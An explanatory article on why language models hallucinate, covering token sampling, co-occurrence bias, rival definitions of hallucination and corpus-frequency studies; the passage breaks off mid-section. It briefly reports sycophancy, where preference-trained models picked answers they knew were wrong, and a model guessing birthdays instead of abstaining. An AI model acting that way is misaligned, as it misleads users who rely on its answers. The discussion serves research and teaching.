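# Hallucination in language models: word co-occurrence as a cause of fabrication, and how hallucination is measured

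## How language models write, and what counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output from a language model that reads as plausible fact but is false, or that lacks support in the document the model had to work from. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Typical hallucinations are references to papers or court rulings that don't exist. Such failures have become less common, according to a February 2026 press release from AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The press release announced a review by more than 100 experts, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still lists highly reliable text without false statements among the things that current systems cannot produce.

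One popular explanation for hallucination is word association, in which models put together words and names that often appeared together in their training text. To judge this explanation, readers need to know something about how a model produces text.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far (the context), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the calculation for the next token. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

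Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. In the example above, at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) describe still higher settings as approaching pure randomness.

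Sampling can produce a false statement by chance alone. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, plain sampling will output the wrong one about one time in ten. Greedy decoding avoids this error, but it always outputs a false continuation when that continuation is the most probable one.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a corpus (a very large body of text, much of it from the internet), remove duplicates and some harmful material, and have a neural network predict it token by token. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a penalty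 of 2.53. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

Predicting the next word can require several kinds of knowledge. The Stanford slides that accompany the textbook list some sentences whose last words a model has to predict. One requires a grasp of English usage to supply "enormous" as a stronger word than "big". Another requires arithmetic to give the square root of 4, and a third requires a fact about the world to name Virginia Woolf after a mention of her essay *A Room of One's Own*. In all three cases, the same penalty measures how well the prediction agrees with the corpus. If the corpus contained the wrong author, training would push the weights towards that author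 just as hard.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then reward some outputs and penalise others (reinforcement learning). Sometimes the rewards reflect human preferences. For mathematics and programming, they can depend directly on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. There is usually no such check for obscure biographical details.

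Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. They produce these steps by the same token-by-token loop, and the steps become part of the context for the answer. The same safety report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning wrongly answered "sugar cube" and gave a fluent, point-by-point defence, which included the claim that a white cube appears dark when it is in coffee. A reasoning system's steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it gave the answer "coffee bean".

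### Toronto, Ottawa and the limits of counting

Co-occurrence is how often two words or names appear in the same stretch of text in a corpus. The stretch can be a sentence or a whole document, and the choice changes the counts.

Suppose that "Canada" appears near "Toronto" 80 times and near "Ottawa" 20 times. A program that only follows these counts would complete the sentence "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto", which scores 80/(80+20), or 0.8. It would also name Toronto as the largest city in Canada, which is correct, but it would still be relying only on the counts. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, a study of co-occurrence bias, uses the same two cities in a hypothetical example. Co-occurrence bias means preferring a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer.

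Suppose the program also uses the word "capital" from the question, and that this word appears in 4 of the 80 Toronto passages and 16 of the 20 Ottawa passages. Among the passages that contain both "Canada" and "capital", Ottawa leads by 16 to 4, so plain counting gives the right answer. More context makes counting more accurate, but as the sequences get longer, most of them soon stop appearing in the corpus at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens, and any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of them.

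Older n-gram language models had this problem because they stored how often each word followed the previous few words. A modern model stores no such table. It bases each prediction on the whole context, which can run to many thousands of tokens, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes. Because the network has learned general patterns, it can give sensible probabilities to sentences that appear nowhere in its corpus. It is therefore not a counter like the one in the Toronto example, but it might still behave like one some of the time, and only tests can show how often.

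The early tests found a strong resemblance between language models' predictions and simple statistics of their training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained small models and compared their predictions with rules built from counts in the same training text. Each rule kept some of the preceding tokens, dropped others and treated others as wildcards. The best-fitting rule agreed with the model's top choice of next token 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These figures are high partly because Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. Nguyen stresses that the result describes the predictions but does not explain why different rules fit in different places.

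*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots, taken during pretraining, of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. As training went on, the predictions matched the counts of single words and word pairs less closely, and the counts of longer sequences more closely. Larger models moved further from the counts of short sequences than smaller ones did.

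This does not prove that models work by counting, for two reasons. Any good predictor of English will correlate with the counts, because real sentences do too. The researchers also built their test set only from sentences with no capitalised word after the first, which removes nearly all names. The 98% therefore describes ordinary vocabulary and has little bearing on whether a model completes a sentence with Toronto or Ottawa.

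*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many current models answer that one should walk, presumably because short distances are associated with walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The tempting associations came from a collection of word associations, not from counts in the models' training text. The results are therefore evidence that salient associations can outweigh the rest of a question, but they don't show whether those associations are salient because of corpus counts.

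### Hallucination, fabrication, error, abstention

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of the dissertation that Adam Kalai, the first author, completed in 2001 (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the three searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound plausible for a computer science dissertation of that period, but none is correct.

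These answers are hallucinations because they are plausible and false. They are also fabrications, which are hallucinations that present something nonexistent as real, in this case a dissertation with that title. If a chatbot had given the correct title with the wrong year, the answer would have been a hallucination but not a fabrication, since the work exists. A misspelt word in the title would be a plain error, because it does not give the reader a false fact. The line between plain errors and hallucinations is not always clear, and researchers draw it in different places.

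"I don't know" would have been an abstention, which is neither a correct answer nor a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same Chinese company, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It should have abstained, but in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

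All these labels describe the output, not its cause. A model that learned the true title in training but sampled a wrong token by chance can produce the same false title as a model whose training corpus never included the true one. The labels also don't imply intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, separates hallucination from human misinformation partly because the system does not aim to deceive and is not aware that it is wrong.

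### A borrowed word

The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots. *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces it to a 1982 technical report by John Tait, who applied it to a text-analysis program that detected an expected story regardless of the input's actual content. Image researchers used the term for desirable results. In 1985, Eric Mjolsness used it for the generation of clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and around 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for the detail their algorithm added to blurred faces.

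The current use of "hallucination" comes mainly from research on machine translation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that researchers comparing the first neural translation systems with older ones noticed that the new systems sacrificed accuracy for fluency, though they did not yet use the word. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Researchers studying summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the meaning later widened again to include false statements about the world in general and, recently, mistaken actions by AI agents. By January 2023, The New York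 Times was explaining the term to its readers, in a passage that Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) quotes.

Pearson dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes falsehood sound like a lapse in a machine that otherwise reports reality. Pearson has a point, since the same loop produces both the invented dissertation titles and real ones. But that doesn't explain why a model gets Virginia Woolf right and the dissertation wrong.

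Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction causes fabrications. Shao expects hallucinations to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues think the cause lies elsewhere, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their view, errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. Other possible causes are word association, facts too rare to learn, grading that rewards guessing over abstaining, and a failure inside the network to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

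A measured hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination and what the rate is a percentage of. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. They counted every detail the article didn't support, even if it was true. One summary mentions the "2016" London mayoral election, a correct date that the article never gave, and a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Both count as hallucinations, though only theKnown false name would mislead a reader. If a model declines 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of the other 60 wrong, its hallucination rate could be reported as 10% of the questions or 17% of the answers.

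## What the surveys say about definitions, categories and causes

Researchers disagree about whether a true detail that the source doesn't contain, like the "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race, is a hallucination, because they compare the output with different things. Some compare it with the source document, some with facts about the world, some with the model's training data, and some with the same model's answers to rephrased questions.

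### A true date under different schemes

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article being summarized. In one case, the article names Sadiq Khan as Zac Goldsmith's likely main rival, but a system called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks, such as the date "2016". Because that date is correct, they also call it a factual hallucination, and they accept such additions if they improve the summary.

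If every unsupported detail counts as a hallucination, people hallucinate about as often as the systems did in 2020. The annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of the BBC journalists' summaries and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the four systems' summaries. The journalist who summarised the mayoral article also wrote "2016". But more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false, whereas the researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses separate labels for true and false additions.

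In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues kept the two terms but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. The date "2016" is extrinsic under both sets of definitions. The "former London mayor" becomes extrinsic, because it is unclear from the article whether Khan had ever held the office. Ji and colleagues even count a real person's email address, memorised from the training corpus, as a hallucination if it was not in the input.

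Both schemes need a source document, and a chatbot often has none. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two broad groups in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Factuality hallucinations contradict real-world facts, as when a model names Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. This second group includes algebra mistakes. It also includes some true statements, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that it is Paris.

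In this scheme, "2016" is not a factuality hallucination, and it is unclear whether it is a faithfulness hallucination. Huang and colleagues' example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to some mountain ranges. That summary contradicts the text it is based on, but "2016" contradicts nothing. They also use "factual fabrication" in their own sense, for claims that nobody can check against established knowledge, such as claims about unicorns in Atlantis. The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation would count as "factual inconsistency", because a record of the real title exists.

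Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide hallucinations into three kinds, according to the summary in *HAD* (2025), a paper on models trained to detect hallucinations. The output can conflict with the input, with the context (what the model wrote earlier) or with facts. The date conflicts with none of these, so it is not a hallucination under this scheme.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that Huang's and Zhang's schemes mix up hallucination with factual error. Bang and colleagues compare the output only with what the model had access to, its training data and the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one contradicts the input or is not supported by it. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, that answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but it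 is not a hallucination by their definition. A user might instead supply a document that gives a false location for the 2024 games and ask what the document says. The answer "Paris" would then be a hallucination, even though the games were held there, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues keep the definitions separate so that researchers can measure two kinds of progress separately. A model that abstains when its confidence is low hallucinates less but has no more information than before, while a model with access to a search engine can give more correct answers without getting any better at identifying questions it can't answer. Bang and colleagues also point out that judging whether a statement is true requires an outside authority, which is sometimes hard to agree on.

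Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, which has some odd consequences. Huang and colleagues list "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb" as a typical hallucination, which models learn from a common misconception, but Bang and colleagues' definition would exclude it. A model trained on much of the internet could also repeat a popular conspiracy theory without hallucinating. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contains, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia, and they ask about invented names that no corpus should contain.

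Their scheme classes "2016", which Maynez and colleagues use to illustrate extrinsic hallucination, as an intrinsic hallucination, because the article does not support it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt these terms in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and apply them the same way. In their test with supplied documents, a correct statement counts as hallucinated if the document doesn't support it.

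Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use "extrinsic" in another sense, for information that is absent from the "ground truth", the correct answer that the evaluator holds. Their example is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", which they accept may be true. In the same passage they also speak of information missing from the source, as if the source and the ground truth were the same thing. The date "2016" is missing from the article but appears in the journalist's summary, which served as the reference answer, so whether it counts as extrinsic depends on which of the two it is checked against.

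| Scheme | What the output has to agree with | Is the added "2016" a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | The article | Yes, extrinsic (and factual) |
| Ji and colleagues | The article | Yes, extrinsic |
| Zhang and colleagues, as summed up in *HAD* | The input, the model's earlier output and the facts | No |
| Huang and colleagues | The world, the input and the instructions | Not a factuality hallucination; unclear for faithfulness |
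| Bang and colleagues | The training data and the input | Yes, intrinsic |
| Alansari and Luqman | The "ground truth" | Yes if that means the article, no if it means the reference summary |

"Extrinsic" can mean absent from the source document, inconsistent with the training data or absent from the reference answer, so two papers that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may have measured different things.

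### How researchers define the term in practice

Several groups have checked how consistently researchers use the word "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected definitions from fourteen bibliographic databases. Among those from 2023 alone, one refers to output unfaithful to the training data, another to text that the input does not support, and a third to convincing but incorrect statements. Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications on natural language processing (NLP) and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a rating scale for users of language models, they too found that definitions vary, as well as a gap between researchers' definitions and the experience of people affected by hallucinations.

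In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count. They searched 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in the main NLP conferences and two journals, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination (or confabulation) and human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms occurred, read the top 150 and kept 61, which described 64 evaluations in which people looked for hallucinations.

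Five of the papers gave no definition. In 11, it was unclear what the annotators had checked the output against. Only seven checked it against outside knowledge, and most of the rest used the input. This partly reflects the tasks, since 31 of the 64 evaluations were of summaries, which are naturally compared with their source. Some definitions were loose. One set of instructions defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual". Another paper, on medical discharge notes, counted missing information as well as incorrect information, although omissions are not hallucinations under any of the schemes above.

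Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that definitions differ in three respects: what the output must agree with, whether a hallucination must contradict that reference or only lack support in it, and how many types of error there are. They ask researchers to state all three. This would settle most of the disagreements about "2016" but would not make older results comparable.

### Answers that change when the question is rephrased

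Flouro and Chadwick (2026) propose a much narrower definition in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. They reserve "hallucination" for answers that change when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning. They count a wrong answer that stays the same across rephrasings as an ordinary error, due to bias or missing knowledge, and a confident guess as a failure of calibration, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

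To measure this, they write k versions of a question and have the model answer each by greedy decoding, without random sampling. The question's score, called PC@k, is the share of the k answers that match the most common one, so it is 0.6 if six of ten answers agree. The model's "semantic stability" is the average score over all questions.

Flouro and Chadwick tested one model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. Its stability rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after they removed about 32% of the weights with their own compression method. Their more detailed results, from ten versions of each of 50 questions, are less impressive. Compression raised the score on arithmetic problems from 0.296 to only 0.316, and lowered the score on factual questions from 0.440 to 0.232. They attribute the fall to the compressed model settling on stable wrong answers, but stable answers, even wrong ones, should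 have raised the score. They also say that the original model's arithmetic answers varied in format, which suggests that some of the measured instability was unrelated to content.

One of their examples shows what is wrong with the definition. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, and scored 0.20. The compressed model answered the Sun and scored 0.60. By their definition the compressed model hallucinates less, although a user would be more likely to get the same false answer every time. Flouro and Chadwick acknowledge that stability is not correctness and advise reporting both. The measure could help find unreliable answers, but the definition would exclude most of what other researchers study as hallucination. "2016" would count only if it appeared with some wordings of the request and not others. Flouro and Chadwick also have a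 commercial interest, as their company, SparseTech, is developing the compression method and has a patent pending.

### Confabulation and bullshit

Critics also dispute the word itself. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. A language model that invents a court case has not misperceived anything, and the full title of *AI Hallucinations* calls the term a misnomer. One definition the paper collected describes hallucination in language models as a "distortion of perception", the kind of confusion that critics worry about.

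Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the term for when people with certain memory disorders fill gaps with false memories without intending to deceive. Bang and colleagues use it for a model that describes the collection of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, and it fits that case well. It fits the Edison example less well, because there the model has learned something false and has no gap to fill.

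In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit" as an alternative term. They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter is someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true. In their view, this describes all of a model's output, including the true parts. But most people want a term that distinguishes fabrications from true statements, and this one doesn't. Complete indifference to truth is also hard to reconcile with studies, cited by Huang and colleagues, which found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are true.

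Defenders of the word "hallucination" claim less for it than its critics suppose. Ji and colleagues justify it by a resemblance in the results. Hallucinated text is fluent and seems grounded in something real, so it is hard to tell from other text, much as a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* borrows only the idea that a standard questionnaire can measure something subjective, and it explicitly denies any equivalence between minds and machines. All three words suggest a human cause, whether faulty perception, faulty memory or a bad attitude to truth, but none of these causes has much to do with how researchers measure hallucination. A measured hallucination rate could change a great deal depending on which definition in the table is used, but it would not change with the choice of word.

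### The causes that surveys list

Surveys usually sort the causes of hallucination by stage: data, training, and inference, when the model generates text. Alansari and Luqman use six stages. They add model architecture and evaluation, and split training into pretraining and fine-tuning.

The surveys by Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Alansari and Luqman have no section on how they chose their papers. By contrast, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, report that they searched four databases for work from 2020 to 2025 and found 157 candidates, of which 112 looked relevant. They dropped seven duplicates, five papers because of their language and 58 because they could not get the full text, then kept 30 of the remaining 42. Because so many full texts were missing, and because one condition for inclusion was that a paper gave enough detail to fit their scheme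 of stages, the 30 papers can illustrate the scheme but cannot confirm that it fits the research as a whole.

Ji and colleagues put mismatched training examples first among the causes of hallucination in the data. For example, to train systems that write short biographies, researchers had paired the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles with the articles' opening sentences. In 62% of the pairs, the sentence contained information missing from the box, so the training rewarded systems for adding facts. The BBC summaries have the same problem. Mismatched examples do not fully explain hallucination, since another study found it even where the examples matched closely.

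For chatbots, Huang and colleagues list falsehoods in the corpus, repeated passages, social biases, and missing or outdated knowledge as causes of hallucination. The evidence for repeated passages is an experiment which found that models favour phrases that occur many times in the corpus. That this leads to false statements is an inference. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that, when asked for red fruits other than apples, starts its list with red apples, but they do not name any model that did this. Lamba and colleagues' evidence for biased data is even less relevant to hallucination. They cite a finding that models respond to Arabic prompts by suggesting ravioli, whiskey or the name Roseanne, suggestions that may well show cultural bias but are not false statements.

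Several of the causes in training have experimental support. One is exposure bias. During training the model always continues real text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. The three best-known surveys here (Ji's, Huang's and the list in *HalluLens*) all mention it, and Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of machine translation. Another cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In experiments, models trained on human preferences sometimes chose a clearly wrong answer even though they could identify it as wrong.

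Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may cause hallucination, because a model trained to give answers it did not learn in pretraining learns to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had only one citation for this conjecture, to John Schulman. By 2025, Bang and colleagues could cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), which found that fine-tuning a model on new facts encourages hallucination.

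The evidence that flaws in the attention mechanism cause hallucination has not improved in the same way. Huang and colleagues attribute some errors to attention that spreads too thinly over long texts, citing Hahn (2020) and Chiang and Cholak (2022). Bang and colleagues name attention as a possible cause and cite the same two papers. Both papers are about the mathematical limits of attention, and neither measures false statements. The link may be real, but repeating the citations adds no evidence for it.

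Random sampling is the main suspected cause of hallucination at the generation stage. Ji and colleagues cite a study of dialogue systems that linked more hallucination to top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most probable ones. They conjecture that the added randomness causes the increase. They also cite evidence that models sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the document they are given.

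Surveys of this kind can show which causes researchers have proposed and where the evidence is. Readers cannot use them to estimate how many hallucinations each cause accounts for, because the experiments used different models, tasks and definitions. A cause is not more certain because many surveys list it, since they may all cite the same experiment.

Co-occurrence is a minor item in these lists. Ji and colleagues do not name it, although they mention systems that learn wrong correlations and mix up similar entities. Huang and colleagues include it as one of about fifteen causes, under the heading "knowledge shortcut". Their example is a model that gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, which they say "might" be due to how often the two names appear together. They name no model that gave this answer, so the example may be hypothetical, like the one in the co-occurrence study they cite.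 Readers could easily take it for an observed error.

The other studies behind the "shortcut" measured different things. One measured how close together words appear in the text, and another, by Kandpal and colleagues (2023), measured how many relevant documents the corpus contains. Bang and colleagues also cite Kandpal and colleagues as evidence that models have too little information about rare subjects. The two explanations predict different errors. If misleading associations cause the errors, wrong answers should tend to be names that often appear with the subject, as Toronto does with Canada. If missing knowledge causes them, errors should be concentrated on rare facts, and the wrong answers need not be names that often appear with the subject.

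## Do errors follow word counts in the training data?

Researchers can look for signs of misleading associations and missing knowledge by counting names in a model's training corpus. Low accuracy on rare facts does not by itself show co-occurrence bias. Showing that bias also requires knowing which wrong answers the model gave and why, but most corpus studies measure only how accuracy varies with frequency.

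### Forty-one kinds of fact

For *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi tested language models on facts from LAMA-TREx, which covers 41 relations such as birthplace, employer and official language. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, for example Canada, capital and Ottawa. A template turns the fact into a sentence that stops where the object belongs, and the model has to continue it. Kang and Choi kept only facts whose answer was a single entry in the vocabularies of their main models. They set aside 20,662 facts for further training and tested the models on the other 8,856.

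The main models were GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and three smaller GPT-Neo models, all from 2021. Their training corpus, the Pile, is public, so Kang and Choi could count co-occurrences in the text the models had learned from. According to the slides for their paper, *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of LLMs* (2023), a program lists the documents that contain each name. In the slides' example, the list for Canada starts with documents 1, 13 and 17, the list for Toronto with 3, 13 and 17, and the list for Ottawa with 1, 7 and 14. On these entries alone, Canada shares two documents with Toronto and one with Ottawa. Each shared document adds one to the count, even if the names are many pages apart.

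For each fact, Kang and Choi listed every object that was a correct answer for some subject in the same relation, then picked the one that appeared in the most documents with the fact's subject. This counting method got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did with the same list of options. A model could therefore do well on this test by counting alone, though the matching scores don't show that GPT-J does so, since the two methods may have gotten different questions right.

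They then sorted the facts by the share of the subject's documents that also contained the right answer. All four models were less accurate on facts with a lower share. GPT-3.5 and two versions of ChatGPT got more facts right overall but showed the same pattern. Those models were not trained on the Pile itself, so its counts were only a stand-in for the counts in their actual training data.

The results above concern rare facts. For co-occurrence bias, the relevant figure is that 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, GPT-J gave Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, and Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents while Nokia did in 1,744. It also gave London instead of Detroit as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, whose name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. These counts are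 based on names, so they include documents about any other Tim Mitchell. The other 62% of failures did not fit this pattern, and averaged over all failures, the right answer appeared in 46% of the subject's documents and the wrong one in 35%.

The 38% also varies, from 0% to 95% as the right answer gets rarer. Much of this rise is arithmetic, though Kang and Choi take it to mean that the bias is worse for rare facts. The 0% is for facts where every document about the subject contains the right answer, so no other word could appear in more of them. The 95% is for facts where the right answer appears in about 1% of the documents, so almost any familiar word would appear in more. Showing that GPT-J is biased toward words that often appear with the subject would require comparing its wrong answers with wrong answers picked at random from the same list, which Kang and Choi don't do. Better evidence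 is that, even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average. But words like "London" and "France" appear in documents on all sorts of subjects, so their overall frequency might also explain this.

Further training on the 20,662 facts raised accuracy a good deal, and all but the smallest model memorised most of them. The facts the models missed still tended to be those whose subject and object rarely appeared together in the Pile. Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for these errors, because the models had just seen the answers.

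Kang and Choi also tried "debiased" finetuning, in which they dropped the 10%, 30% or 50% of training facts with the most frequent pairs. They compared a model finetuned without the most frequent half with one finetuned without a random half. On the original training facts, the debiased model did better on rare pairs and worse on frequent ones, which is not surprising, since it had seen more of the rare pairs and fewer of the frequent ones. On the test facts, the two models hardly differed.

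### Facts with few documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, had already found a similar pattern in quiz questions. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?", using software that recognises different names for the same person or place. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Mathematical arguments about fabrication use the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

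Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions about rare facts. The estimate extends a straight-line trend far beyond the models they tested, and it matters less now that models can look things up. When they gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy was highest on questions with few related documents in the training data. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a substantial improvement on such questions when the system first retrieves a related document from the model's own pretraining data, so the data contained information that the model could not recall unaided.

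These are results about facts that models miss. Kandpal and colleagues did not check whether BLOOM's wrong answers were frequent companions of the subject.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Pairs that often appear together differ from rare pairs in other ways. More documents state the fact, both names tend to be famous, the question may be easier, and people are more likely to ask it. Many questions in TriviaQA, the quiz dataset used for the BLOOM figures, are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Any of these differences could raise accuracy even if models didn't use co-occurrence itself.

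Kandpal and colleagues tested several of these explanations. On a second set of questions, people were most accurate on those with few relevant documents, so rare questions are not simply harder. However, these people had the relevant text in front of them, so their scores measure reading more than memory. Fame alone does not explain the pattern either. When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either one no longer predicted model accuracy.

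In their best test, they first trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a second model on what was left. This removed about 30% of the corpus. On questions that had originally had many documents, the second model did much worse than the first. If those questions had simply been easier, the second model would still have done well on them, so the documents themselves must matter. The deletion would also have removed any quiz pages that gave the question together with its answer.

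Deleting a document removes both the statement of the fact and the association between the names. In a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both names, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing of use. A co-occurrence count is therefore a rough estimate of how often the corpus states the fact. When the right answer often appears alongside the name in the question, a model would give the same output whether it had learned the fact or only picked up the association. Even a steep rise in accuracy with frequency can't show which of the two happened, but experiments that vary the training text more finely can.

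*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated the causal effect of subject-object co-occurrence from existing data on 32 models, without retraining any. It found that co-occurrence influences the predictions of models similar to BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. The estimate depends on a diagram of what causes what, which the researchers based on their own expertise and say could be refined.

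*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, recognise a fact more readily when it is stated from a frequent name to a rare one than when it is stated the other way round. The number of documents containing both names is the same in either direction, so co-occurrence cannot explain the difference.

### Films, songs and basketball players

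Ni, Bi and colleagues (*Popular but Wrong*, 2025) asked six models who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. Because the training data was not available, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both subject and answer, and measured an entity's fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in, since Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between its counts and those from four training corpora for TriviaQA questions.

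Ni and colleagues ranked the questions by the subject's fame, the answer's fame and the co-occurrence of the two. They then calculated each measure's partial correlation with accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after controlling for the other two measures. On songs, co-occurrence had the highest partial correlation for every model. The largest was 0.39, for Llama-3-8B, which means co-occurrence accounts for about 15% of the variation in that model's accuracy that the two kinds of fame leave unexplained. On films, co-occurrence ranked highest for four of the six models, and the film's own fame ranked highest for ChatGPT and Qwen2.5-7B.

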